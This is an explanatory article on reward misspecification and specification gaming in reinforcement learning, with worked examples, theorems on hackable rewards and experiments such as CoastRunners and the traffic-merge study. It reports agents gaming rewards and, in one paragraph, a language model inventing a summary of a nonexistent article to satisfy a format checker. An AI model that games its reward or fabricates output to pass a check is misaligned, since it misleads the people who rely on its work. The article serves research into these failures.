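# Reward misspecification and the cost of repeated reward engineering in reinforcement learning

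## What is a misspecified reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Designers write a reward function, a rule that gives the program a number for each step it takes, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. Reward misspecification occurs when the reward function gives the most reward to some behaviour other than the one the designers wanted. Designers usually find the fault by watching the trained system, then change the reward and train again. Writing, testing and revising rewards is called reward engineering, and it takes expert labour and computing time.

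### States, actions and return

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. An agent (the learning program) acts in an environment, which may be a video game, a simulated robot or the physical world. At each step the environment has a state, such as the positions of all the boats in a race. The agent observes some or all of that state and takes an action, such as steering left. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In most current systems a neural network computes the policy, and training changes the numbers inside the network.

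Training aims at the sum of rewards over a whole episode, called the return, and usually gives later rewards less weight:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. OpenAI gives two reasons for discounting: people generally prefer cash now to cash later, and an infinite sum of undiscounted rewards may not converge to a finite value.

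The environment and the policy can both be random, so the same policy may earn different returns on different runs. Training therefore searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G]$. The algorithm runs the current policy, records the rewards, makes the actions that led to high returns more likely, and repeats. The designer's goal affects this procedure only through the rewards $r_t$.

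### True rewards and proxies

Designers often have a measure of success separate from the reward, called the task metric. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, illustrate the difference with a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves about a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The task metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. A designer may still reward the agent for quenching its thirst, because many algorithms then learn the task faster. Booth and colleagues accept that such a reward, though it differs from the metric, encodes the task if the policy that maximises it matches the policy that maximises the metric.

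Theorists distinguish the true reward, which would express the designer's intent exactly, from the proxy reward, which somebody wrote down and the algorithm optimises. The true reward is mostly an idealisation. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) point out that in real applications it exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and that even the designer cannot access it as a function.

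How far may a proxy stray before it does harm? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, take a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. Suppose the proxy pays 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. It produces some ties that the true reward would break, but it never ranks two cleaning plans the wrong way round. If the proxy pays for the attic alone, cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, while the true values are 1 and 2. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable when two policies exist that the functions rank in opposite orders:

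$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

This standard is so demanding that almost any imperfect reward fails it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including those that act at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. They concede that the definition is conservative, since it covers anything that optimisation could make worse, however unlikely. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a rival definition that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did. The formal question is still open, but for somebody repairing a reward,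 the useful test is closer to the one in *Hungry Thirsty*: a reward is misspecified when its difference from the true reward changes which behaviour scores best.

A misspecified reward can lead to specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They use "specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward. Reward hacking is the narrower case in which the agent exploits the reward used to train it.

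Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some writers apply "reward hacking" to the exploitation of any evaluation, even after training has ended. One of their tests shows why it is worth distinguishing reward hacking from specification gaming. They gave language models a batch of tasks in which one task file was empty, and told them that the checking program looked only for an answer to every task in roughly the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of an article that did not exist. This is specification gaming, but it is not reward hacking in the narrow sense because the model was not being trained.

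### The CoastRunners boat race

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described what became the standard example of a misspecified reward. They had used OpenAI's Universe software to train an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most players try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

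The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored higher than a boat could by completing the course normally, and on average 20 per cent higher than human players. The post doesn't give raw scores or the number of human players, so the figure is one team's report about one agent. The failure doesn't depend on the exact percentage, because the boat scored well without racing.

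Krakovna and colleagues read the target points as a shaping reward, an extra reward along the way that is meant to help an agent learn. In this case, it changed the best policy from finishing the race to circling. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, put more weight on the track. With the targets in slightly different places, or with no lagoon, the same scoring rule would probably not have produced a boat that circles forever. On their account, judging a reward function requires examining the environment where it is used. This seems right, and it makes the designer's job harder, because the scoring rule looks harmless on its own.

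Suppose, for illustration, that each target is worth 10 points and a boat hits one every 5 steps. Finishing the course takes 100 steps and ends the episode, so the boat hits 20 targets. It could instead reach the lagoon in 20 steps and circle there, hitting three targets per 15-step lap, until the episode ends at 200 steps. The boat scores at the same rate on both routes, but the episode lasts twice as long if it circles, so it hits 40 targets and scores 400 points instead of 200.

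A designer who saw this might add a 300-point bonus for finishing. The table shows the return for three plans with and without the bonus.

| Plan (all figures invented) | No bonus, $\gamma = 1$ | No bonus, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Bonus of 300, $\gamma = 1$ | Bonus of 300, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight round, finish at step 100 | 200 | 123 | 500 | 233 |
| Circle until step 200, never finish | 400 | 168 | 400 | 168 |
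| Circle six times, then finish at step 190 | 380 | 165 | 680 | 210 |

Without discounting, the bonus gets the boat over the line, but only after 90 steps in the lagoon. A designer who had compared only the first two plans would not have expected this third one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same bonus works because waiting reduces its discounted value. Whether the repair succeeds therefore depends on the discount factor, which is unrelated to the race.

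### Two faults that resemble a wrong reward

A policy can also fail when its reward is correct, most simply because the algorithm never learns to collect it. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and return to the surface. A program can easily detect when a player has done this, and rewarding only that would match the goal. But agents succeed so rarely that they can't learn from this reward, so researchers often train them on the game's running score instead. This substitute is misspecified. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of progressing towards the amulet.

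Leike and colleagues built small test worlds that separate the two faults. Each world has a visible reward function, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which records what the designers want. They call a failure a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ. They can make this distinction because they wrote both functions. A designer without a written performance function can at least check how much reward the bad behaviour earned. The CoastRunners agent outscored people, so weak learning could not explain its failure to finish. If it had scored far below them, the cause would have been unclear, and rewriting the reward might have been wasted effort.

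The other fault is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained on a correct reward learns a different goal that coincided with it during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, without changing the reward function, greatly improved the result.

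An agent with this fault still acts competently, unlike one that has broken down. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, steering well around obstacles while its reward fell further and further below zero. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which they class as a failure of capability.

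Checking how much reward the agent earned helps to tell these cases apart. The misbehaving agent earned a high reward in CoastRunners but a low one in CoinRun once the coin was moved. The distinction depends partly on definitions, though. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so by their definition a coin that never moves during training is a specification fault, even if the reward itself is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both problems, because its designers may write an imperfect goal and the system may then generalise badly from it.

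### Why the fault appears late

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the objective the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). Although the designer can read the written objective at any time, its errors may become apparent only in the system's behaviour, because predicting what a reward function will produce requires knowing which policy scores highest under it. In any large environment, finding a high-scoring policy is what training does.

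Ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to that policy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that proxy and true reward were negatively correlated in only one of four environments, yet reward hacking also occurred where the correlation was clearly positive. A weak algorithm can also hide a fault in the reward, so a reward that gave acceptable results may stop doing so when the algorithm improves. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification, where a poorer one would have produced something closer to the intended behaviour. Skalse and colleagues cite a case from Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated environment, in which better optimisation produced a cartwheeling movement that beat earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator.

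Fixing a reward runs into the same difficulty. Dharna and colleagues recount how the designers of a training environment based on the strategy game StarCraft II rewarded teams of agents for damaging enemy units, including the units' shields, some of which regenerate. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again instead of destroying the enemy. After a patch removed that exploit, agents found a way to break the simulator. Changing the rule for shield damage is a small edit, but it doesn't change a policy already trained under the old rule. The designers have to train again, from scratch or from the existing policy, to see what behavior the new rule rewards.

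## Why is a hand-written reward so often wrong?

A designer can often match a task exactly by rewarding only success, such as bringing back the amulet in NetHack. This kind of reward is sparse, meaning that the agent receives it only at rare events. An agent that has never succeeded has received zero reward on every attempt, so training has no better attempt to reinforce. If success takes ten correct moves in a row and an untrained agent picks each move at random from four, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If the task takes twenty moves, it will succeed about once in a trillion.

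A dense reward gives feedback on most steps, so the agent can distinguish a promising attempt from a poor one long before it first succeeds. But the designer has to assign values to partial progress, and any of those values can change which behaviour scores best.

Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, compares several rewards for an agent that should cross a grid to a goal as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per step matches the task, because the return is then the negative of the travel time, but it gives an untrained agent no information about direction. A reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step provides that information, but the return is highest for an agent that makes as many approaching moves as possible, which it can do without ever arriving. A reward of 0 for an approaching step and −1 for any other removes the incentive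 to delay, and it works as long as the designer knows which moves lead to the goal. If somebody moves the goal, or if a wall means that the quickest route begins in the other direction, the agent learns the wrong moves. Knox's advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them" is sound, but it does not solve the problem of slow learning.

### A reward for getting closer

Suppose an agent stands three steps from a goal. The designer cares only about arrival and pays 5 for it. To speed up learning, the designer also pays 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for a step away. The arriving step therefore earns 6, and the episode ends there. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects

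$$1 + 0.99 \times 1 + 0.99^2 \times 6 = 7.87$$

An agent that steps forward, steps back and repeats this for ever collects 1 on every second step:

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} = 50.25$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the goal earns 6.76 and stepping endlessly earns 5.26, so the agent now goes to the goal under the same rule.

Once the discount factor passes about 0.92, the agent does better by delaying its arrival. An agent one step from the goal gets a reward of 6 by arriving. If it steps back, returns and then arrives, its discounted reward is $\gamma + 6\gamma^2$, which is more than 6 when $\gamma$ is above that threshold. Each further detour then increases the total again. A designer who wants to keep a discount factor of 0.99 can instead raise the arrival reward from 5 to about 49, but at 0.999 it has to be about 499. The fault is easy to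 miss when scoring states one at a time, as experts tend to do, because each reward looks reasonable on its own.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent earned reward whenever it headed for the goal, and heading the other way cost it nothing. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on part of each lap and giving none of it back on the rest. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives a household example, in which an agent rewarded each time it sweeps up trash might dump the trash back out to sweep it up again.

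### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

These loops pay because the agent keeps what it gained on the way forward when it goes back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of shaping that takes the gain back. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

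$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that any policy that is best with this term is also best without it, and the other way round. To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[ \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because the potential of each intermediate state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. Only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the last state has potential zero, or if the episode never ends and discounting shrinks the last term to zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does afterwards.

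In the three-step example, let the potential be minus the number of steps remaining, so that it is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first step forward earns a shaping reward of $0.99 \times (-2) + 3 = 1.02$, and stepping back again earns $0.99 \times (-3) + 2 = -0.97$. The discounted shaping rewards add up to 3 whether the agent goes straight to the goal, steps back and forth forever, or stands still at the start, earning 0.03 at every step. Only the reward for reaching the goal makes the agent's total reward differ between these three behaviours.

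| Reward | Discount factor | Return for going straight | Return for stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for arriving, nothing else | 0.99 | 4.90 | 0 |
| 5 for arriving, nothing else | 0.9 | 4.05 | 0 |
| The same, plus 1 per step towards the goal | 0.99 | 7.87 | 50.25 |
| The same, plus 1 per step towards the goal | 0.9 | 6.76 | 5.26 |
| 5 for arriving, plus the potential term | 0.99 | 7.90 | 3.00 |
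| 5 for arriving, plus the potential term | 0.9 | 7.05 | 3.00 |

In the last two rows, the gap between the plans is the same as before shaping. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of course slides on the theorem, that the same shift applies to every policy, not only the best one. A policy that is nearly best under the shaped reward is therefore nearly best under the original, which is useful because real training seldom finds the exact optimum.

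Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, may alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result by characterising all the changes that preserve optimal policies.

### Why designers seldom use it

The theorem has been available since 1999, yet it has had little effect on some of the work that seems to need it most. Knox reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and found shaping in 13 of them, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and for keeping away from other vehicles. Of the papers examined in full detail, eight used shaping. None of these used a recognised safe method or separated the shaping terms from the reward that expressed the task, and only two acknowledged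 that they were using shaping. Eight papers on driving can't establish how common this practice is in other fields, but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes robotics as also relying mostly on ordinary shaping.

One obstacle is finding a good potential. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if $\Phi(s)$ equals the highest return obtainable from state $s$, but that is what training is supposed to discover. The designer can estimate that return in a small grid. Ng and colleagues tested the method on a grid where each attempted move worked 80 per cent of the time, and set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Nobody has a comparable formula for a robot learning to walk.

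The gain in speed may also be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two kinds of shaping on a humanoid robot and found only marginal benefits in convergence speed, but the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale. This lower sensitivity may matter more than speed to someone who has to tune a reward by repeated training, because a term that tolerates a badly chosen weight needs fewer rounds of correction.

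Many algorithms keep a Q-value, an estimate of the return that will follow, for each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates throughout learning as leaving the reward alone and starting those estimates at the potentials. A designer using such an algorithm can therefore put the hint into the starting estimates instead of changing the reward function.

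Knox warns that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions. Without discounting, for example, every policy must eventually reach a terminal state. Designers can also assign the wrong potential to terminal states. Suppose the potential rises from 0 at the start to 3 at the goal, and the episode also ends if the robot falls over. Because the sum telescopes, a robot that falls one step from the goal keeps a potential of nearly 2, while one that stays upright near the start keeps almost nothing. To prevent this, the designer has to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

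Finally, designers sometimes want to change the best policy, which a potential-based term cannot do. A penalty for jerky steering, for example, is usually meant to change it. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) compares methods of reward design by whether they preserve the best policy, whether people can interpret the result and whether it speeds up learning. A step reward of 1 is easier to interpret than the 1.02, −0.97 and 0.03 of the worked example. Preserving the best policy helps only if the original reward was right. If the designers of the CoastRunners agent had added a potential-based bonus for progress along the track to the game's score, circling in the lagoon would still have been the best policy.

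### What the designer leaves out

A hand-written reward function gives no weight to anything its author forgot or could not have foreseen. If the designer scored only grass and dirt, for example, lava on the map has no effect on the reward. Lindner and Shah ask how a reward for cleaning a room should account for a business card with gum on it, which might be trash or have sentimental value. The reward would also have to specify whether clothes on the floor belong in the wash or the closet, and where the notebooks go. Most people would easily answer these questions as they came up, but few would think of them all in advance.

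An agent usually isn't neutral about what its reward omits, because avoiding damage takes effort and effort lowers its reward. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and a vase stands on the direct route across a room. Going through the vase takes six steps and going around it takes eight. If the reward has no term for the vase, the robot scores two points more by breaking it than by going around it.

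The harm from a misspecified reward can grow as the agent gets better at maximising it. Skalse and colleagues discuss a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who studied proxies that include only some of the features people care about. They assumed that each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the one before and requires giving up more of something else. An optimiser then keeps giving up the omitted features for ever smaller gains in the included ones. Under suitable assumptions, true reward can fall without limit. Those assumptions fit an economy with scarce resources, but many reinforcement learning tasks don't satisfy them.

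A reward can include every relevant feature and still give them the wrong weights. In the cleaning robot example from the first section, if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, which has a true value of 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues suggest as an intuition that a designer may safely overlook details as long as all of them together matter less than any one detail that the reward includes.

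The weights are even harder to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Knox imagines a driving reward that pays 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This ranks the three outcomes correctly, but a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and crashes the other 10 per cent has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so the agent prefers it to staying parked, though few passengers would. To get this right, the designer needs to know how many successful trips are worth one crash, as well as how the outcomes rank.

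### Why almost any two rewards can conflict

When each room was worth 1, the first section's proxy that ignored only the kitchen was unhackable, because it never reversed the true order of two cleaning plans. That depends on each plan either cleaning a room or not. If the robot can decide at random whether to clean a room, the proxy can rank a worse robot above a better one. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, scores only 0.9 on the proxy on average, but has an average true value of 1.9.

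Skalse and colleagues showed that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their argument begins by rewriting the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right] = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the policy's discounted visit count, the expected number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The formula multiplies each reward by its visit count and adds up the results. In the three-step example, the agent that steps back and forth makes 50.25 discounted steps forward, each with a reward of 1, and 49.75 discounted steps back, each with a reward of 0, so its return is 50.25. The return is always linear in the visit counts, however complicated the rewards are.

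This gives the problem a geometry. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. A policy's return measures how far it lies along that direction. Take two reward functions and keep only the parts of them that a change of policy can affect. Call these parts $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. If neither is zero and they point in different directions, consider a small move along

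$$v = \frac{r_1}{\lVert r_1 \rVert} - \frac{r_2}{\lVert r_2 \rVert}$$

Moving to the new point changes the return under the first reward in proportion to $r_1 \cdot v = \lVert r_1 \rVert (1 - \cos\theta)$, which is positive, and the return under the second in proportion to $r_2 \cdot v = -\lVert r_2 \rVert (1 - \cos\theta)$, which is negative. The two rewards therefore rank the old and new points in opposite orders. The new point must also correspond to a policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may act at random, small changes to the action probabilities can reach every nearby point.

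The theorem covers any set of policies, including the set of all policies, that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with all its small variations. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, either they are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order, or at least one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return.

The paper's abstract summarizes this result: two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This summary omits equivalent rewards, such as a reward and the same reward doubled, which are never hackable. "Constant" also has to refer to the return. A potential-based term used as the whole reward varies from step to step, but it gives every policy the same return, so it is trivial in the sense of the theorem.

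Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for two sets of policies that training is likely to produce: those within a fixed margin of the best return, and those that are almost deterministic but still explore occasionally. It holds because both sets contain open sets. They also infer that a reward for a narrow task such as washing dishes, however well written, is bound to disagree somewhere with a reward that expresses everything a person cares about. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, and the theorem's limits support that caution.

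### Exceptions to the theorem

If the set of policies is finite, it may contain no policy at the new point. Skalse and colleagues show that any true reward then has a useful proxy, meaning one that is unhackable but neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. To construct it, they gradually rotate the reward's direction towards one that would reverse the ranking of some pair of policies. Just before the reversal, the rotating reward gives both policies the same value, which doesn't contradict the true reward's ranking.

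*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one straight line. If they do, rotating the reward until two policies with different visit counts tie makes all the policies tie, so the resulting reward is trivial. The added condition excludes only this degenerate case and does not change the broader conclusion.

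An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so the exception covers a natural case, though it can still be narrow. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies, and found that rewards could produce 12 of the 24 possible orderings. In each of the 12, a simplified reward could tie one particular pair of policies, but tying three made all four equal. Knowing that a safe proxy exists also doesn't help a designer recognise one, because checking a proxy against the definition requires the true reward.

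A reward can be hackable without ever being hacked in training. The definition of hackability treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it doesn't matter if its reward ranks that behaviour too low. They do worry about simple behaviours with low proxy reward and high true reward, because an agent that finds them early in training may lead people to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true reward. A more realistic measure would weight each pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order by how likely training is to encounter it, or ignore pairs where the loss in true reward is small. The rival definition from *Correlated Proxies* partly does this by considering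 only the policy that is best for the proxy, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

Whether a hackable reward does damage depends partly on how hard the algorithm optimises it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied cases where optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. They generated several kinds of small environment, including grids, trees and random transition tables. For each environment, they drw two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make closer and more distant proxies. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard and tracked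 the true reward.

The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. This figure does not estimate how often hand-written rewards fail, because the rewards were random, the environments had at most a few hundred states, and a proxy that did harm from the outset would not have counted. But the pattern appeared even with arbitrary rewards in simple environments, so it does not require an especially ingenious agent. The effect was milder in agents that discounted later rewards more heavily.

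Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern with the same geometry of visit counts. The visit counts that policies can produce form a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, this first stretch raises both rewards. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and follow it, and the proxy reward rises more slowly. After enough turns, the path may lower the true reward.

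This suggests when to stop. Let $\theta$ now be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between the proxy and the path's current direction. In the worst case the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ from the path, and it starts to fall when that sum passes 90 degrees. That happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The designer can measure $\cos\varphi$, because it is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in the visit counts, divided by the most that any direction could give. The rule is therefore to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

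$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert r_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

where $r_{\text{proxy}}$ is again the part of the reward that a change of policy can affect. With $\theta$ at 30 degrees, training stops once the proxy is improving at less than half the maximum rate. With $\theta$ at 10 degrees, it can continue until the rate falls to about 17 per cent. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping here rules out a fall in true reward. If the rate of improvement declines steadily during training, as they expect of most algorithms, this is also the best stopping point for the worst case.

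In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any one of the possible true rewards within the angle would begin to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising, so they recommend it mainly where avoiding the fall is essential. It also requires the policies' visit counts, which take a lot of computation to estimate in large environments.

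The hardest quantity to supply is $\theta$. If a program learned the reward from data, the amount of data gives some idea of how accurate the reward is. A designer who wrote the reward by hand has no such data and would need another way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgement of what trained policies do. If the estimate of $\theta$ is too small, the guarantee fails, and in the worst case the policy does as badly as one trained without early stopping.

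## How is specification gaming studied?

Researchers have to learn from observation and experiment how often training finds policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, and how much harm results, because neither follows from the hackability theorem. The oldest method is to collect cases.

### Collecting cases

By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of specification gaming by combining existing lists and adding contributions from other researchers. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. The arm learned to flip the block over, which raised the bottom face and was easier than lifting the block and placing it on the blue one.

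The reward was a fixed amount for getting the face above 3 centimetres, though a reader of this summary might think it grew with height. The arm could therefore earn the full reward by flipping the block where it lay. It is easy to leave a detail like this out of a short list entry, but anyone repairing the reward would need it.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller reward would also require the block's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, conditions that are obvious once stated.

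The collection showed that specification gaming happens in many kinds of system and helped distinguish the causes. Some cases come from bad reward shaping, and some from a condition missing from the reward, as with the Lego block. Others come from simulator faults, one of which allowed a simulated robot that was supposed to walk to hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

Nobody knows how many training runs the 60 cases came from, so they give no failure rate. People are also more likely to report a failure that is funny or surprising, and they have little reason to report a reward that worked. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, describes much of the existing evidence as observational because somebody noticed the exploit after the fact. A list of exploits also leaves out how long the repairs took.

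Deciding whether to list a case as specification gaming takes judgement. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and helped it win a match. They know of no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones.

### Building the fault on purpose

Measuring how often a faulty reward does harm requires choosing the faults beforehand and knowing the true reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt did both in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated environments. In the first, the agent controls some of the cars on a road network. In the second, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it plays Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river shooting at enemies. In the fourth,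 it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments, each with a known fault. Some used the right measures but gave them the wrong weights. Others substituted a different measure, such as average speed instead of commuting time, and one measured the right thing over too small an area. The researchers trained agents on each proxy and scored the agents on the true reward.

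They also varied how capable the agents were, mostly by multiplying the number of parameters in the neural network by between 100 and 10,000. As further checks, they trained for longer, let the agent control a car's acceleration more finely, and gave the COVID agent better information by increasing the rate of random testing.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
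|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Different measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Area too small | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health costs penalised too little | Weights | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost ignored | Different measure | Yes | Yes |
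| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Different measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Different measure | Yes | No |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies. It fell for three of the four that used a different measure but only one of the four that used wrong weights, though that is too few cases to support a general rule.

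A proxy marked "no" in the table was not necessarily safe. When Pan and colleagues trained longer on the Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, true reward rose at first and then fell. Some agents trained with the shooting penalty also found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

The clearest case is a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The proxy reward was for high average speed, and the true reward was for short commutes. In an example with invented figures, ten cars are on the main road, one is waiting to join, and each has a kilometre to go. If the car merges and all eleven travel at 20 metres per second, the average journey takes 50 seconds. If it stops on the slip road, the other ten can travel at 25 metres per second, which raises the average speed of all eleven to 22.7. Those ten journeys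 take 40 seconds each, but if the stopped car is still there after 300 seconds, the average journey for all eleven takes at least 64 seconds.

In a driving experiment by Pan and colleagues, small networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road instead. At that size, proxy reward jumped and true reward dropped. The researchers call such a jump a phase transition, and they found phase transitions in four of the five harmful cases.

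These jumps can limit how much designers save by testing a reward on a small network before training a large one. With this reward, the small network would have learned a sensible policy, and designers would have had little warning of what a larger one would do.

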